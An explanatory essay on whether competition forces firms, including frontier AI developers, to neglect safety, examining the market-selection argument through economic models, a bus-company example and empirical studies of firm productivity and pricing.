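# Does competition force firms to neglect safety? The survival-of-the-fittest argument and its limits

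## What does the survival-of-the-fittest argument claim about firms and safety?

According to the survival-of-the-fittest argument, only firms that maximise profit survive in a competitive market. A firm that earns less than it could has less money to invest and less to offer its customers, so it loses ground to firms that earn more. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman gave the argument its classic form around 1950, using it to justify treating companies as profit-maximisers whatever their managers think they are doing. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. They argue that a developer that spends more on safety than the spending earns back will fall behind, and a less careful rival will take its place.

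The argument rests on a handful of economic terms, and these are easier to see in a more ordinary trade.

### Two bus companies

Suppose two bus companies run the same route through a town. Each takes £1,000,000 a year in fares and spends £950,000, leaving a profit of £50,000. Each checks its brakes monthly and is considering weekly checks, which would cost another £30,000 a year. Weekly checks would also prevent some crashes, a benefit worth an average of £50,000 a year. The company would receive £20,000 of that benefit through lower repair bills, lower insurance premiums and keeping passengers it would otherwise lose. The other £30,000 would go to people such as pedestrians and car drivers, whose injuries nobody fully compensates.

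Profit maximisation means choosing the available action with the highest expected discounted profit. Expected profit is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, and discounting means that a pound next year counts for a little less than a pound today. A company that maximises profit stays with monthly checks, because weekly ones cost it £30,000 and return £20,000. Weekly checks would still be well worth the money for the town as a whole, because they also bring other people a benefit of £30,000 that never enters the company's accounts. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

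In symbols, let *c* be the cost of a safety measure, *b* what it returns to the firm and *e* what it saves everybody else. The firm gains from the measure if *b* > *c*. Society gains if *b* + *e* > *c*. The trouble lies in between, where

*b* < *c* < *b* + *e*,

and a firm neglects safety, in the sense the argument needs, when it leaves out measures of that kind. Nobody in this debate claims that competition stops a firm from taking precautions that pay for themselves.

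Whether one of the bus companies can do the weekly checks anyway depends on its slack, the profit it can forgo without failing or losing its position. With £50,000 of profit, it can give up £10,000 and still cover its costs. Stiffer competition reduces this slack. In the textbook extreme, perfect competition, a great many firms sell an identical service, anyone may enter the trade, and customers know every price and take the lowest. New bus companies then keep entering as long as there is money to be made, and the fare falls until it only just covers costs, including an ordinary return on the owners' capital. *Maximum Maximization*, a blog post on this theory, explains that price equals marginal cost (the cost of carrying one more passenger) in the short run and also equals average cost in the long run, which leaves no slack. A company that falls £10,000 short every year eventually runs out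 of money, which is why the post calls profit maximisation the "sole sustainable managerial motivation" under perfect competition.

A monopoly, by contrast, can stay in business indefinitely as long as its price is no lower than its average cost, according to the same post. It has market power, the ability to keep prices above cost without losing most customers to rivals. A bus company with the only licence for a route has a lot of market power, so it can afford to check its brakes every week. But its managers may well spend the money on something unrelated to safety, such as repainting the buses.

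### The argument applied to AI

Dominik Hermle makes this argument in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 July 2024 and released as a recording by The Nonlinear Library (2024). Under the heading "Only Profit-Maximizers Stay At The Frontier", Hermle argues that a developer that cares about safety must stay at the frontier to understand the newest models, attract the best researchers and justify its spending on computing power. Staying there costs enormous sums, which only profit-driven technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can supply. These backers will not risk that much money on a developer that might hold back a finished model out of conscience. The essay concludes that even the most safety-minded developer has to behave like an uncompromising profit-maximiser, or its backers will take their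 money and computing power elsewhere.

Hermle concludes from this that outsiders should expect little from unusual corporate structures or safety frameworks, because companies will drop both once they become inconvenient. Safety frameworks are a developer's published policies on which safeguards or pauses follow when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Hermle argues that legislation should ensure safety, and that people should treat AI companies' policy work with the suspicion they normally reserve for lobbyists.

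In the essay's own account, backers require only the *impression* that a developer pursues maximal profit, which weakens the argument. Investors cannot see every action open to the company, so a developer that offers them a high enough return may keep their support while forgoing some profit they never knew was available.

Robert Armstrong reached much the same conclusion in April 2026, in the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies*. AI companies, he wrote, will seek the highest return for their shareholders within the limits set by law, and when their internal principles get in the way "profit will win every time". He thinks the profit motive and the common good align most of the time, but that companies deal with their externalities only when forced to. He applies the argument to executives as well as firms: investors will sack a chief executive who strikes the wrong balance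 between safety and competition, and a company that puts safety first risks "technological irrelevance". Armstrong accepts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sincerely wants to avoid bad outcomes, but thinks this makes no difference to the result.

As evidence of the pressure, the Financial Times column cites a newspaper report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had missed internal targets for sales and users. The report moved the whole Nasdaq stock index. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) describes later "hysteria" online after Anthropic told investors that quarterly revenue had grown by around 50 per cent, down from 140 per cent earlier in the year. Both episodes show investors reacting to sales, not punishing a company for a safety measure. To conclude that they would do so, one must also assume that safety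 reduces sales.

### Four premises

That missing step is one of several. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Market selection is strong. More profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close, quickly enough to matter.
2. Selection therefore removes departures from profit maximisation, including the habit of paying for safety that does not earn back its cost.
3. Safety lowers profit, at least for the measures in dispute.
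4. AI developers are subject to the same selection as other firms.

Without strong selection, the bus company with weekly checks merely earns £40,000 a year instead of £50,000. If each company owns buses worth £1,000,000 and puts all its profit into buying more, the careless one grows by 5 per cent a year and the careful one by 4. If they start out equal, the careful company still has 48 per cent of the buses after ten years, and 38 per cent after fifty. Selection favours the careless company, but slowly enough for a careful manager to have a whole career.

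Strong selection would still not guarantee that the weekly checks disappear, because customers and investors judge whole firms. Suppose the careful company finds a cheaper fuel supplier and saves £15,000 a year. Even after paying for the brake checks, it is £5,000 ahead of its rival, and the market will reward it. The checks come under threat only when a competitor buys the same cheap fuel and skips the checks. Competition would therefore eliminate every costly precaution only if there were always some rival that matched the firm's strengths without taking the precaution. That is plausible for bus routes but less obvious for a trade with a few very different companies.

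The argument depends mainly on the premise that safety lowers profit. If safety raises profit instead, competition favors safer firms. Armstrong's remedy is legal liability, which moves part of *e* into *b* in the symbols above. If a court made the bus company pay for half of the £30,000 harm to outsiders, weekly checks would return £35,000 and cost £30,000. Fierce competition would then drive out the company that checked its brakes monthly. Hermle concedes that a safe and reliable model is often the best product to sell, but adds that the incentive to make models safe weakens when the first to reach a new capability earns a great deal of money.

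Without the last premise, the rest of the argument could be true of bus companies without applying to AI. It is reasonable to doubt that premise, because the formal results depend on how firms are funded. A research summary on the grants database Grantome describes a model in which, among firms with the same technology, only those that come closest to maximising profit survive. Firms in that model fund everything from retained earnings and cannot raise outside capital, whereas frontier AI developers depend on it. Investors may put more pressure on a company to make a profit than a product market would, or they may fund it through years of losses.

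The claim that competition forces firms to neglect safety therefore depends on all four premises. Even then, "forces" is imprecise, because selection determines which firms survive but each firm still makes its own decisions. A bus company, for example, can keep checking its brakes even if the expense bankrupts it.

### The reply from a reader

One reader replied to Hermle's post that if markets really worked like natural selection, we should see bare-minimum wages and rampant corner-cutting nearly everywhere, and no voluntary spending on social causes. The reader worked for an organisation that advocates stronger self-governance by AI companies, and admitted to a possible bias. Large companies, the reader argued, depart from maximising profit all the time. They make mistakes or don't bother. Some are entrenched, meaning protected from replacement by rivals, or are so big that their costs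 per unit are lower than anyone else's. The people who run them also have values, which their competitors may share.

Good evidence supports the point about mistakes. *An Economist Sells Bagels* examines more than 80,000 deliveries over thirteen years by a small company selling bagels and donuts. The company was extremely good at judging how many to deliver to each customer, but its prices were too low for the entire period. Raising them would have lost so few sales that revenue would have gone up. The study's explanation is that firms come close to maximizing profit on decisions where they get frequent, clear feedback, and stray where they don't. Serious accidents are rare, so safety looks like an area where firms stray. But a firm that can't tell what safety is worth to it may just as easily spend too little on it as too much.

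The values of the people who run a firm do influence what it does. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling wanted managers' contracts to serve shareholders, but even they started from an owner who weighs money against the other satisfactions of running a business, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. In the reader's stronger version, if the heads of all the leading AI companies worry about the same dangers, none of them is under pressure from a rival without such worries, but that would hold only until such a rival appeared.

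The reader also doubted that safety and profit conflict as often as Hermle supposes. A major accident or misuse of a model could drive away a developer's investors and staff and draw the attention of regulators, and a company close to winning a race has a lot to lose. Racing might therefore make a company more reckless or more careful, and the reader admitted finding no good argument that settles which.

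The reply cites OpenAI and Anthropic as direct counterexamples. At that time, OpenAI capped the profits its investors could receive and Anthropic had a corporate form that signals a purpose besides profit, yet both had raised large sums. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find that both companies still raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals override those investors and decide how much profit to sacrifice. This counts against the idea that capital flows only to developers that look like pure profit-maximisers, but it does not show that either company has sacrificed much profit. Fried and Reiter also see a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" in the arrangement, which suggests that the companies' freedom to be careful is not secure.

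The reader offered three explanations for such arrangements: the people in charge care about more than profit, social responsibility helps a company make money, or the companies are entrenched enough to afford it. A developer that delays a release for more testing may be giving up profit or protecting it, and an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone which premise has failed.

### A strong claim and a weak one

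Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The strong claim is that *no* firm in a competitive market can keep spending more on safety than is profitable. The weak claim is that competition pushes firms *on average* towards less of this extra spending, with exceptions that may be large and lasting.

Armstrong's "every time" and Hermle's heading both state the strong claim. American lawyers use similar language. Francis (2025) reports that the Department of Justice has argued, and a federal appeals court has held, that profit maximisation by businesses is a principle of antitrust law and not a question of fact. Such a rule may help judges predict what two merging companies will do, but it is not evidence of how companies behave, because a court that treats profit maximisation as a principle does not have to check whether companies actually do it.

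Some people inside the industry hold the weak claim. In an open letter quoted by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, current and former employees write that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special corporate structures will not be enough to change this. This is the weak claim because some people resist incentives. The reader who commented on Hermle's post takes a similar view, expecting frontier companies generally to maximise profit, though not perfectly and not always at the expense of safety. The reader still calls for binding constraints on them.

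A single developer that kept its position for years while verifiably giving up profit for safety would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Testing the weak claim requires comparing many firms under more and less competition. The claims also lead to different advice. If the strong claim is true, a conscientious founder or board can't make a firm safer, and only outside changes such as law and liability can help. If only the weak claim is true, those changes still matter, but so does who runs the company. Most of Hermle's recommendations, which are to place less hope in self-governance and scrutinize lobbying more, require only the weak claim.

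## When does a market weed out firms that do not maximise profit?

The premises that market selection is strong and that it removes departures from profit maximisation go back to 1950, when Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* how a market could sort firms even if nobody inside them calculated anything. He claimed less than people usually take from the paper.

### Alchian's travellers

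Alchian began by denying that profit maximisation can guide a firm's decisions. Because the future is uncertain, each action open to a firm has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. Suppose a bus company can open a route that earns more on average but might lose a fortune, or one that reliably earns less. Following the economist Gerhard Tintner, Alchian thought it was nonsense to ask which route maximises profit, though a manager can prefer one range of profits to the other. Most later economists have ranked such choices by their average profit, but this would not have satisfied Alchian, because an average ignores how widely the outcomes spread.

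In Alchian's account, a firm that makes a profit stays in business and a firm that makes losses disappears, whether its managers planned well, followed a habit or got lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the traffic moves too, though no traveller has changed course. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the travellers.

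The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labour will still have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the industry ends up using less labour. By this logic, higher insurance premiums for careless bus companies would make the average company more careful, even if no manager reacted to them.

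Alchian gave luck a large role in which firms survive. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years. The survival of a bus company that has checked its brakes every week for a century is therefore poor evidence that weekly checks are good business, unless one knows how many such companies started out.

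Alchian then brought deliberate choice back into his argument. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how rules of thumb such as a customary mark-up spread. Some copy badly and stumble on something better. Managers also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the maximum. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a manager cannot tell whether a different choice would have done better.

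### From positive profit to maximum profit

Alchian wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm's success depends on how it compares with its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. The bus company with weekly brake checks still earned £40,000 a year, so it passes this test easily. The missing £10,000 would put it out of business only under perfect competition, where the standards of positive and maximum profit coincide. Alchian knew this reply but thought it relied on a very implausible assumption that concealed an important difference.

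In a 1953 essay on the method of economics, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His example was an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had worked out the geometry of the table. Nobody believes that he has, but he would not be an expert if his shots were not close to the ones those calculations would give. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course. Their managers may be acting from habit or at random, but a business that happens to maximise its returns will prosper and expand. One that does not "will tend to lose resources" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*) and can survive only if someone adds money from outside.

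This is a good reason to expect profitable firms to grow, but a weaker reason to expect the survivors to maximise profit. A firm can survive by making fewer mistakes than its rivals, just as an expert billiard player can win while missing some shots. Friedman's wording, "will tend to", supports the weak claim about competition and safety better than the strong one. He considered it more important than selection that economists had applied the hypothesis countless times without its predictions failing, though he admitted that this evidence was very hard to document.

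Economists still disagree about Alchian's position. Blume and Easley group him with Friedman, while *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) points out that he was more sceptical. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the confusion to Alchian's training in statistics and his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute for the American air force. On this reading, his argument resembles the physics of gases more than biology, because individual firms behave erratically but a large population of them is predictable. Alchian did say that his predictions concerned the make-up of an industry and that no particular firm need change, so a few firms that keep paying for unprofitable safety would not contradict him.

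### What stands in for genes

In biology, natural selection requires individuals to vary, offspring to inherit the variations, and some variants to leave more offspring than others. Alchian matched mutation with innovation, heredity with imitation, and natural selection with positive profits. Each match is imperfect, and the differences affect how selection acts on safety measures.

Firms vary, but perhaps not in the ways that matter for selection. Alchian stressed that a practice becomes common only if somebody tries it first, and that a practice likely to survive is not necessarily likely to be tried. If no bus company has ever skipped brake checks, competition cannot reward skipping them. Nor can it spread a cheaper and safer kind of brake that nobody has invented.

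Inheritance is harder to match because firms do not have children, and the closest equivalent is routine. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who published a well-known book on economic evolution in 1982, describe firms as starting out with rules for making decisions and for changing those decisions from one period to the next. A company that has always checked its brakes weekly will probably do so next year. If it changed the schedule every few months, we could learn little about weekly checks from its profits, and selection would have nothing stable to act on.

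Companies also copy each other's routines, whereas an animal cannot copy a fitter neighbour's genes. A bus company can copy a rival's timetable within weeks, so practices can spread much faster than companies grow or die. The copying is also less accurate, because outsiders see a successful company's new buses and low fares but not its maintenance records, and may copy the wrong things. If the company succeeded because of cheap fuel and happens to neglect its brakes, its imitators might copy the neglect without getting the cheap fuel.

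Among firms, growth takes the place of reproduction. A profitable bus company can buy more buses and use its routines across more of the town, but only if its owners leave the profit in the business. If they spend it on themselves, even the most profitable company in town may never grow.

The economist Edith Penrose objected to the whole biological analogy in 1952. She argued that people in firms act with purpose, and that treating their innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained. Alchian replied the following year that his theory did not depend on biology. According to Levallois, Alchian said he had added the analogy because readers of an early draft thought it would help. In a separate study of Penrose's criticism, Levallois suggests that the dispute involved social and cultural values as well as analysis.

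Alchian's reply is fair, since his example of the travellers from Chicago doesn't depend on genetics. But Penrose's point still matters for safety because, unlike a mutation, a manager who wants to keep weekly brake checks can look for the missing £10,000 elsewhere in the budget.

Biologists have had a similar debate. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues for assuming that every trait of an organism must be useful to it, since traits that are not adaptations can persist in many ways. *A Tale of Two Classics*, which compares the two debates, finds that this "naive adaptationism" accurately describes Friedman's defence of economics. A careful biologist treats usefulness as one hypothesis and tests it against others. Similarly, judging whether brake checks raise a bus company's profit requires finding out what they cost and earn, because the company's survival is only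 weak evidence that they do.

### Assume selection, not its result

Tjalling Koopmans made a more damaging objection in 1957. He wrote that if selection is the basis for believing in profit maximisation, "we should postulate that basis itself" and then work out what follows. Profit maximisation would follow only in certain circumstances.

A follower of Friedman could answer that a simple assumption is useful if it predicts well. That is reasonable for predicting what a fuel tax will do to bus fares, where small departures from maximum profit hardly matter, but it is a poor answer to whether a firm can survive such a departure and for how long.

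From 1964 onwards, Winter, later joined by Nelson, did roughly what Koopmans had asked for by describing how selection might work through retained earnings, the profit a firm keeps and reinvests. The firm that makes the most profit has the most to reinvest, so it grows fastest and comes to dominate. If prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, the industry ends up looking as if every firm had maximised profit.

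They also saw a problem, which Blume and Easley quote: the most profitable rule under some market conditions may not be the most profitable under others. For example, monthly brake checks might be more profitable in ordinary years, and weekly checks after a fatal crash has frightened passengers. A long run of ordinary years could drive out the companies that would have done best after a crash. If the two kinds of year alternate, neither kind of company may get far ahead. Selection also changes market conditions, because a growing firm sells more and so changes the prices that made it profitable.

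### Maximisers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner went further and built a model in which maximising profit bankrupts the firm. An entrepreneur raises money from investors for a business whose earnings vary randomly around an average. The entrepreneur can choose more or less risky ways of running the business and can withdraw money at any time, some of which goes to the investors. The money left in the firm is its reserve, and the firm goes bankrupt when the reserve runs out.

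Profit in this model means the expected discounted value of the money taken out of the firm. Dutta and Radner chose this measure over the firm's earnings because an entrepreneur who maximised expected earnings would keep the firm in business as long as possible and never pay anything out.

A reserve protects the firm against a run of losses, but the owners have to do without the money held in it. Each extra pound in the reserve is worth less to the firm than the one before, so at some point the owners would rather have the money. The most profitable policy is to take out nothing until the reserve reaches that point, and then to take out everything above it. This limits the size of the reserve, and however high the limit, a run of losses large enough to use up the reserve is certain to come given unlimited time. Dutta and Radner prove that a profit-maximising firm fails with probability one,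 and that the average time until it fails is finite.

A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average has no such ceiling. Let *m* be its average yearly earnings, *w* the amount it pays out each year, *y* its initial reserve and *s* the variance of its yearly earnings, a measure of how much they swing. In the simplest version of the model, where the entrepreneur has no choice about risk, the chance that the firm never goes bankrupt is

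1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

as long as *m* is greater than *w*.

Suppose the bus company with monthly checks earns £50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £50,000, and starts with £100,000 in the bank. If the owners take out £40,000 a year, the company has a 55 per cent chance of lasting forever. If they take out £25,000, the chance is 86 per cent.

Suppose the company now checks its brakes weekly, which lowers its average earnings to £40,000. With owners who take out £25,000, its chance of survival is still 70 per cent, higher than that of the careless company whose owners take out more. If the checks also prevent enough crashes to cut the standard deviation to £40,000, the chance rises back to 85 per cent. In this example, frugal owners can more than make up for the cost of the brake checks.

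Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that does not maximise profit can still attract investors, because investors require only the going rate of return. If that rate is 8 per cent and a business can earn 12, its entrepreneur can pay investors their 8 per cent and put the rest towards survival. Only the least productive businesses that still get funded have to maximise profit. This argument depends on some businesses being more productive than others. If anyone could copy the best business instantly and without limit, investors would fund only firms that maximised profit. According to Dutta and Radner, that is the one case in which the market selection argument holds. Even a short delay in copying would leave room for firms that do not maximise profit.

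When new firms enter the model in every period, the profit-maximisers keep failing while some of the other firms never do, so the maximisers' share of all firms shrinks towards zero.

This result refutes the idea that selection *must* favour maximisers, but it offers only limited reassurance about safety. The proof allows unlimited time, so a firm that is certain to fail eventually may still survive for centuries. The model also leaves out takeovers, in which a buyer could acquire a firm with an unusually large reserve and pay out the money. Dutta and Radner had only preliminary results on firms that compete for customers, and these suggested that profit-maximisers may or may not survive.

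In a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, firms that aim to survive become the majority, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. If one careless company owned most of a town's buses, pedestrians would be at risk even if most bus companies were careful. Firms that survive in these models by being careful with their cash may also still put other people's lives at risk.

### Maximisers that win

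Blume and Easley found conditions under which selection does favour profit-maximisers. Their basic model has no random shocks. Each firm has a single owner, who spends part of its revenue and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. There are no capital markets, so the owner cannot borrow or bring in other investors. Everyone foresees prices correctly, and a firm that doubles its inputs doubles its output.

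Which of two firms survives then depends on the return each earns per pound reinvested, multiplied by its owner's discount factor (the value the owner places today on a pound next year). If this product stays higher for one firm by some fixed proportion, the other firm's share of all capital falls to zero. So if two owners are equally patient and have the same technology, a profit-maximiser will eventually drive out a rival that keeps earning less by at least some fixed percentage, however small. This strong claim about competition has been proved for a particular kind of economy.

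The result depends on the owners being equally patient. Suppose the careless bus company gets back £1.05 for every pound it reinvests and the careful one gets back £1.04. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, owners reinvest a share of revenue equal to their discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.97 for the careless owner and 0.99 for the careful owner, who is more patient, and prices stay the same, the careless company grows by 1.9 per cent a year and the careful one by 3.0 per cent. The careless company eventually disappears, although it maximised profit.

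The firms must also be replaceable. If a firm is the only maker of something people want, it cannot disappear, however badly it is run. As its output shrinks, the price of its product rises until the firm is profitable again.

Even among profit-maximisers, the more efficient firms do not always survive. One of Blume and Easley's examples has four firms that turn the same input into two goods, in different proportions. A combination of the first two firms could always produce more of both goods than either of the others. But if customers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, a firm that mostly makes one of them produces too much of it whenever it grows, so the price collapses and the firm loses much of its capital. In simulations, these swings could grow so large that only the two inefficient firms remained. When those two were the only firms in the market, a newcomer with one of the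 better technologies lost its money even if it started with a third of all the capital.

Adding capital markets does not make the selection argument work. If all investors foresee the future correctly, they never fund a firm that fails to maximise profit, so there are no such firms for selection to remove. If some investors make mistakes, selection acts on the investors, and the mistaken ones may prosper. In another example, one investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody were rational, while a second always puts an eighth of his money into an inferior technology. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94 per cent of it. Otherwise the second investor remains in the market, and so does the inferior firm he funds.

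An investor who could forecast correctly no matter what everyone else did would win in some of these examples, but Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that such people exist. They conclude that the capital-market version of the selection argument is even weaker than the version based on retained earnings. Investors who overrate a firm can keep it going for a long time, whether it is careful or careless about safety.

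### How long it takes

These theorems describe where an economy ends up, not when it gets there. For a first estimate of the speed, take a careless firm with market share *s*₁ and a careful one with share *s*₂, growing at rates *g*₁ and *g*₂. Each firm's size grows at its own rate, so the ratio of their shares changes at the difference between the two:

d ln(*s*₁/*s*₂)/d*t* = *g*₁ − *g*₂

The two firms' market shares follow the two-type case of the replicator equation, which biologists use to track the spread of a variant through a population. When the shares are equal, the ratio of the other firm's share to the careful firm's is 1, and its natural logarithm is 0. When the careful firm is down to 10 per cent of the market, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2. Dividing 2.2 by the gap between the firms' annual growth rates gives the number of years the careful firm takes to fall from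 half the market to 10 per cent.

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years for the careful firm to fall from 50% to 10% | Years to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 460 |
| 2 | 110 | 230 |
| 10 | 22 | 46 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

With a gap of 2 points, the careful firm would probably go through several generations of managers and new laws before it fell to a tenth of the market, and buses might no longer be in use by then. With a gap of 50 points, the fall would happen within its founder's lifetime. The strong claim could eventually prove true in both cases, but it would be much use to anyone deciding what to do about safety only in the second.

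Luck slows the sorting further. Suppose the careful firm grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival, but chance independently varies each firm's annual growth with a standard deviation of 10 points. The careful firm still has about a one in three chance of being the larger after ten years, and about one in six after fifty. Someone who looked at a few such firms after a decade could easily conclude that safety pays, or that selection does not exist.

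The growth gap depends on how much profit the companies reinvest and how readily customers switch, as well as on the cost of the safety measure. The same £10,000 of brake checks puts the careful bus company 1 point behind when both companies reinvest all their profit, but only half a point behind when they reinvest half of it. If the careful company instead raises its fares to pay for the checks, and passengers compare fares at the bus stop every morning, it could lose half of them within a year.

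To find out how strong selection is, researchers therefore have to measure how much of the cost of safety a firm gets back, how much of its profit turns into growth, and how readily its customers and investors leave. They also have to compare the result with other differences between firms, such as productivity, which may be much larger. The answer may differ between bus companies and AI developers, and in neither case can it be worked out from theory alone.

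## How much do error, entrenchment and market power keep firms from maximising profit?

Firms in the same trade can differ far more than the two bus companies do. Economists compare firms by total factor productivity, the amount a producer makes from a given combination of inputs such as labour, machinery and materials. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, Syverson (2012) reports that researchers consistently find large and lasting differences, even within industries as narrow as saw blade manufacturing. Syverson found that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs.

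The cost of a safety measure can be small compared with a gap of that size. Weekly brake checks left the careful bus company £10,000 a year worse off, about 1 per cent of its costs. If productivity followed a bell curve with the spread that Syverson found, an otherwise average company that took on this extra cost would drop from the 50th percentile of its industry to the 48th.

Some of the gap comes from better workers or newer machines that the input figures miss, rather than from slack. Productivity is also one source of slack, so the plant at the 90th percentile may have plenty while the plant at the 10th has none. A difference of 1 per cent can determine whether a plant that barely covers its costs stays open.

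Another problem is that most productivity studies measure output by revenue, because few data sets record prices. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson avoided this in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying eleven products that are much the same whoever makes them, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread, block ice and gasoline. The US manufacturing census recorded quantities of these products as well as revenue, so they could separate how much a plant produced from how much it charged.

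Plants that were physically more efficient charged lower prices, so revenue figures had understated their advantage. These plants were less likely to close, but so were plants that faced strong demand, and demand mattered more for survival than efficiency did. Selection therefore acts on profitability, and a wasteful concrete plant can outlast an efficient one if more builders want its concrete. Weekly brake checks help the bus company survive only through the £20,000 they return to it.

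### One price in every store

A plant with low productivity may still be doing the best it can with what it has. Showing that a firm fails to maximise profit means finding a more profitable action it could have taken. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow looked for one in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), using checkout data from 73 American chains of food stores, drugstores and mass merchandisers.

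The most profitable price depends on how readily customers stop buying when the price rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *ε*, the percentage fall in sales that follows a 1 per cent rise in price. If *ε* is constant and greater than 1, and an item costs the store *k*, the most profitable price is

*k* × *ε*/(*ε* − 1).

Suppose a carton of milk costs a chain $1. In a rich suburb *ε* is 3, so the most profitable price is $1.50. In a poorer part of town, where customers watch prices more closely, *ε* is 4 and the most profitable price is $1.33. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that elasticities vary a good deal between stores of the same chain, yet most chains charged nearly the same price in all of them. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million a year in profit by not setting the most profitable price in each store.

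The same chains did much better on their overall price level. Differences in average prices between chains roughly matched the profit-maximising differences implied by the demand estimates. As with the underpriced bagels, feedback may explain the difference. A chain soon notices if all its stores are too expensive, but it never sees what one store would have earned at prices it didn't try.

An annual loss of $16 million sounds hard to overlook. Spread over many products and stores it is easy to miss, because profit changes slowly near its peak. In the milk example, a chain that charges $1.41 everywhere loses only about 1 per cent of its profit on milk in the suburb and 2 per cent in the poorer area. If a price is off by a small proportion *x*, the fraction of profit lost is roughly

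½ *ε*(*ε* − 1)*x*².

If the elasticity of demand is 3, setting a price 10 per cent above or below the profit-maximising level costs a store about 3 per cent of its profit on the item, while a 1 per cent error costs it only 0.03 per cent.

Profit has the same flat peak when a firm can adjust safety in small steps. If a bus company can choose exactly how often to check its brakes, the last check that pays for itself barely does so, and one more would reduce profit only slightly. That extra check would still benefit pedestrians almost as much as the one before. A firm therefore needs very little slack to go slightly beyond the most profitable level of safety. Going far beyond that level can require much more slack, as can a measure that can't be taken in small steps, such as replacing the whole fleet.

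### An experiment in Indian textile plants

DellaVigna and Gentzkow had to estimate what firms would have earned at other prices. In an experiment, researchers can instead change what a firm does and observe the result. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?*, did this with large Indian textile firms, giving some of them free management consulting.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research centre for randomised trials, describes the experiment. It started in 2008 with 17 firms around Mumbai, which had 28 plants. The average firm had about 270 employees and sold $7.5 million of goods a year. Many factory floors were dirty and disorganised, and the cloth had so many oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours that 19 per cent of the factory workforce did nothing but check and mend it.

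Consultants spent about a month examining plants of all 17 firms and told each plant what to change. They then spent four more months helping the 11 firms randomly chosen for treatment. They focused on 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording quality problems by type, reviewing the records daily and keeping the floor tidy.

Quality defects fell by about half in the treated plants. Output rose by 9.4 per cent, and productivity by about 17 per cent within the first year. The estimated gain in annual profit from these changes was around $325,000 per plant, or roughly 7 per cent of an average plant's sales. The sample was only seventeen firms, and the profit figure was not taken from their accounts, but it suggests that the plants had been missing out on substantial profit.

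Lack of information seems to have been the main reason the owners had not done this before, though J-PAL describes the evidence on this point as speculative. Owners knew about common practices, such as measuring defects, but apparently doubted that these would raise profits. They had often never heard of less common ones, such as daily factory meetings.

Competition had not corrected them either. According to Bloom and colleagues, limits on managerial time kept business from moving to better-run firms, so the badly managed ones did not have to close. An owner who can supervise only two or three plants, and trusts nobody outside the family to run another, will not take over a market however good the plants are. Growth was slow, but within three years the treated firms had opened more plants than the others.

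*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the untreated plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. So there was little of the imitation that Alchian expected to carry good habits through an industry even where selection was weak.

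### Are these errors hidden costs?

A defender of Friedman can reply that firms behave *as if* they maximised profit, and that an outsider who thinks otherwise has overlooked a cost. This reply is plausible for retail prices. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports on a Columbia Business School study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales across 1,600 local markets. The study found that a retailer could earn more from one national price than from local prices, depending on the competition it faced.

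This could happen through price wars. If every store manager can match a rival's discount, the chain and its rival may keep undercutting each other until neither makes money. A chain committed to a national price avoids such price wars. Customers may also resent paying more for the same milk than people across town, and the damage to the chain's reputation might never appear in checkout data. People in retail often mentioned brand image to DellaVigna and Gentzkow.

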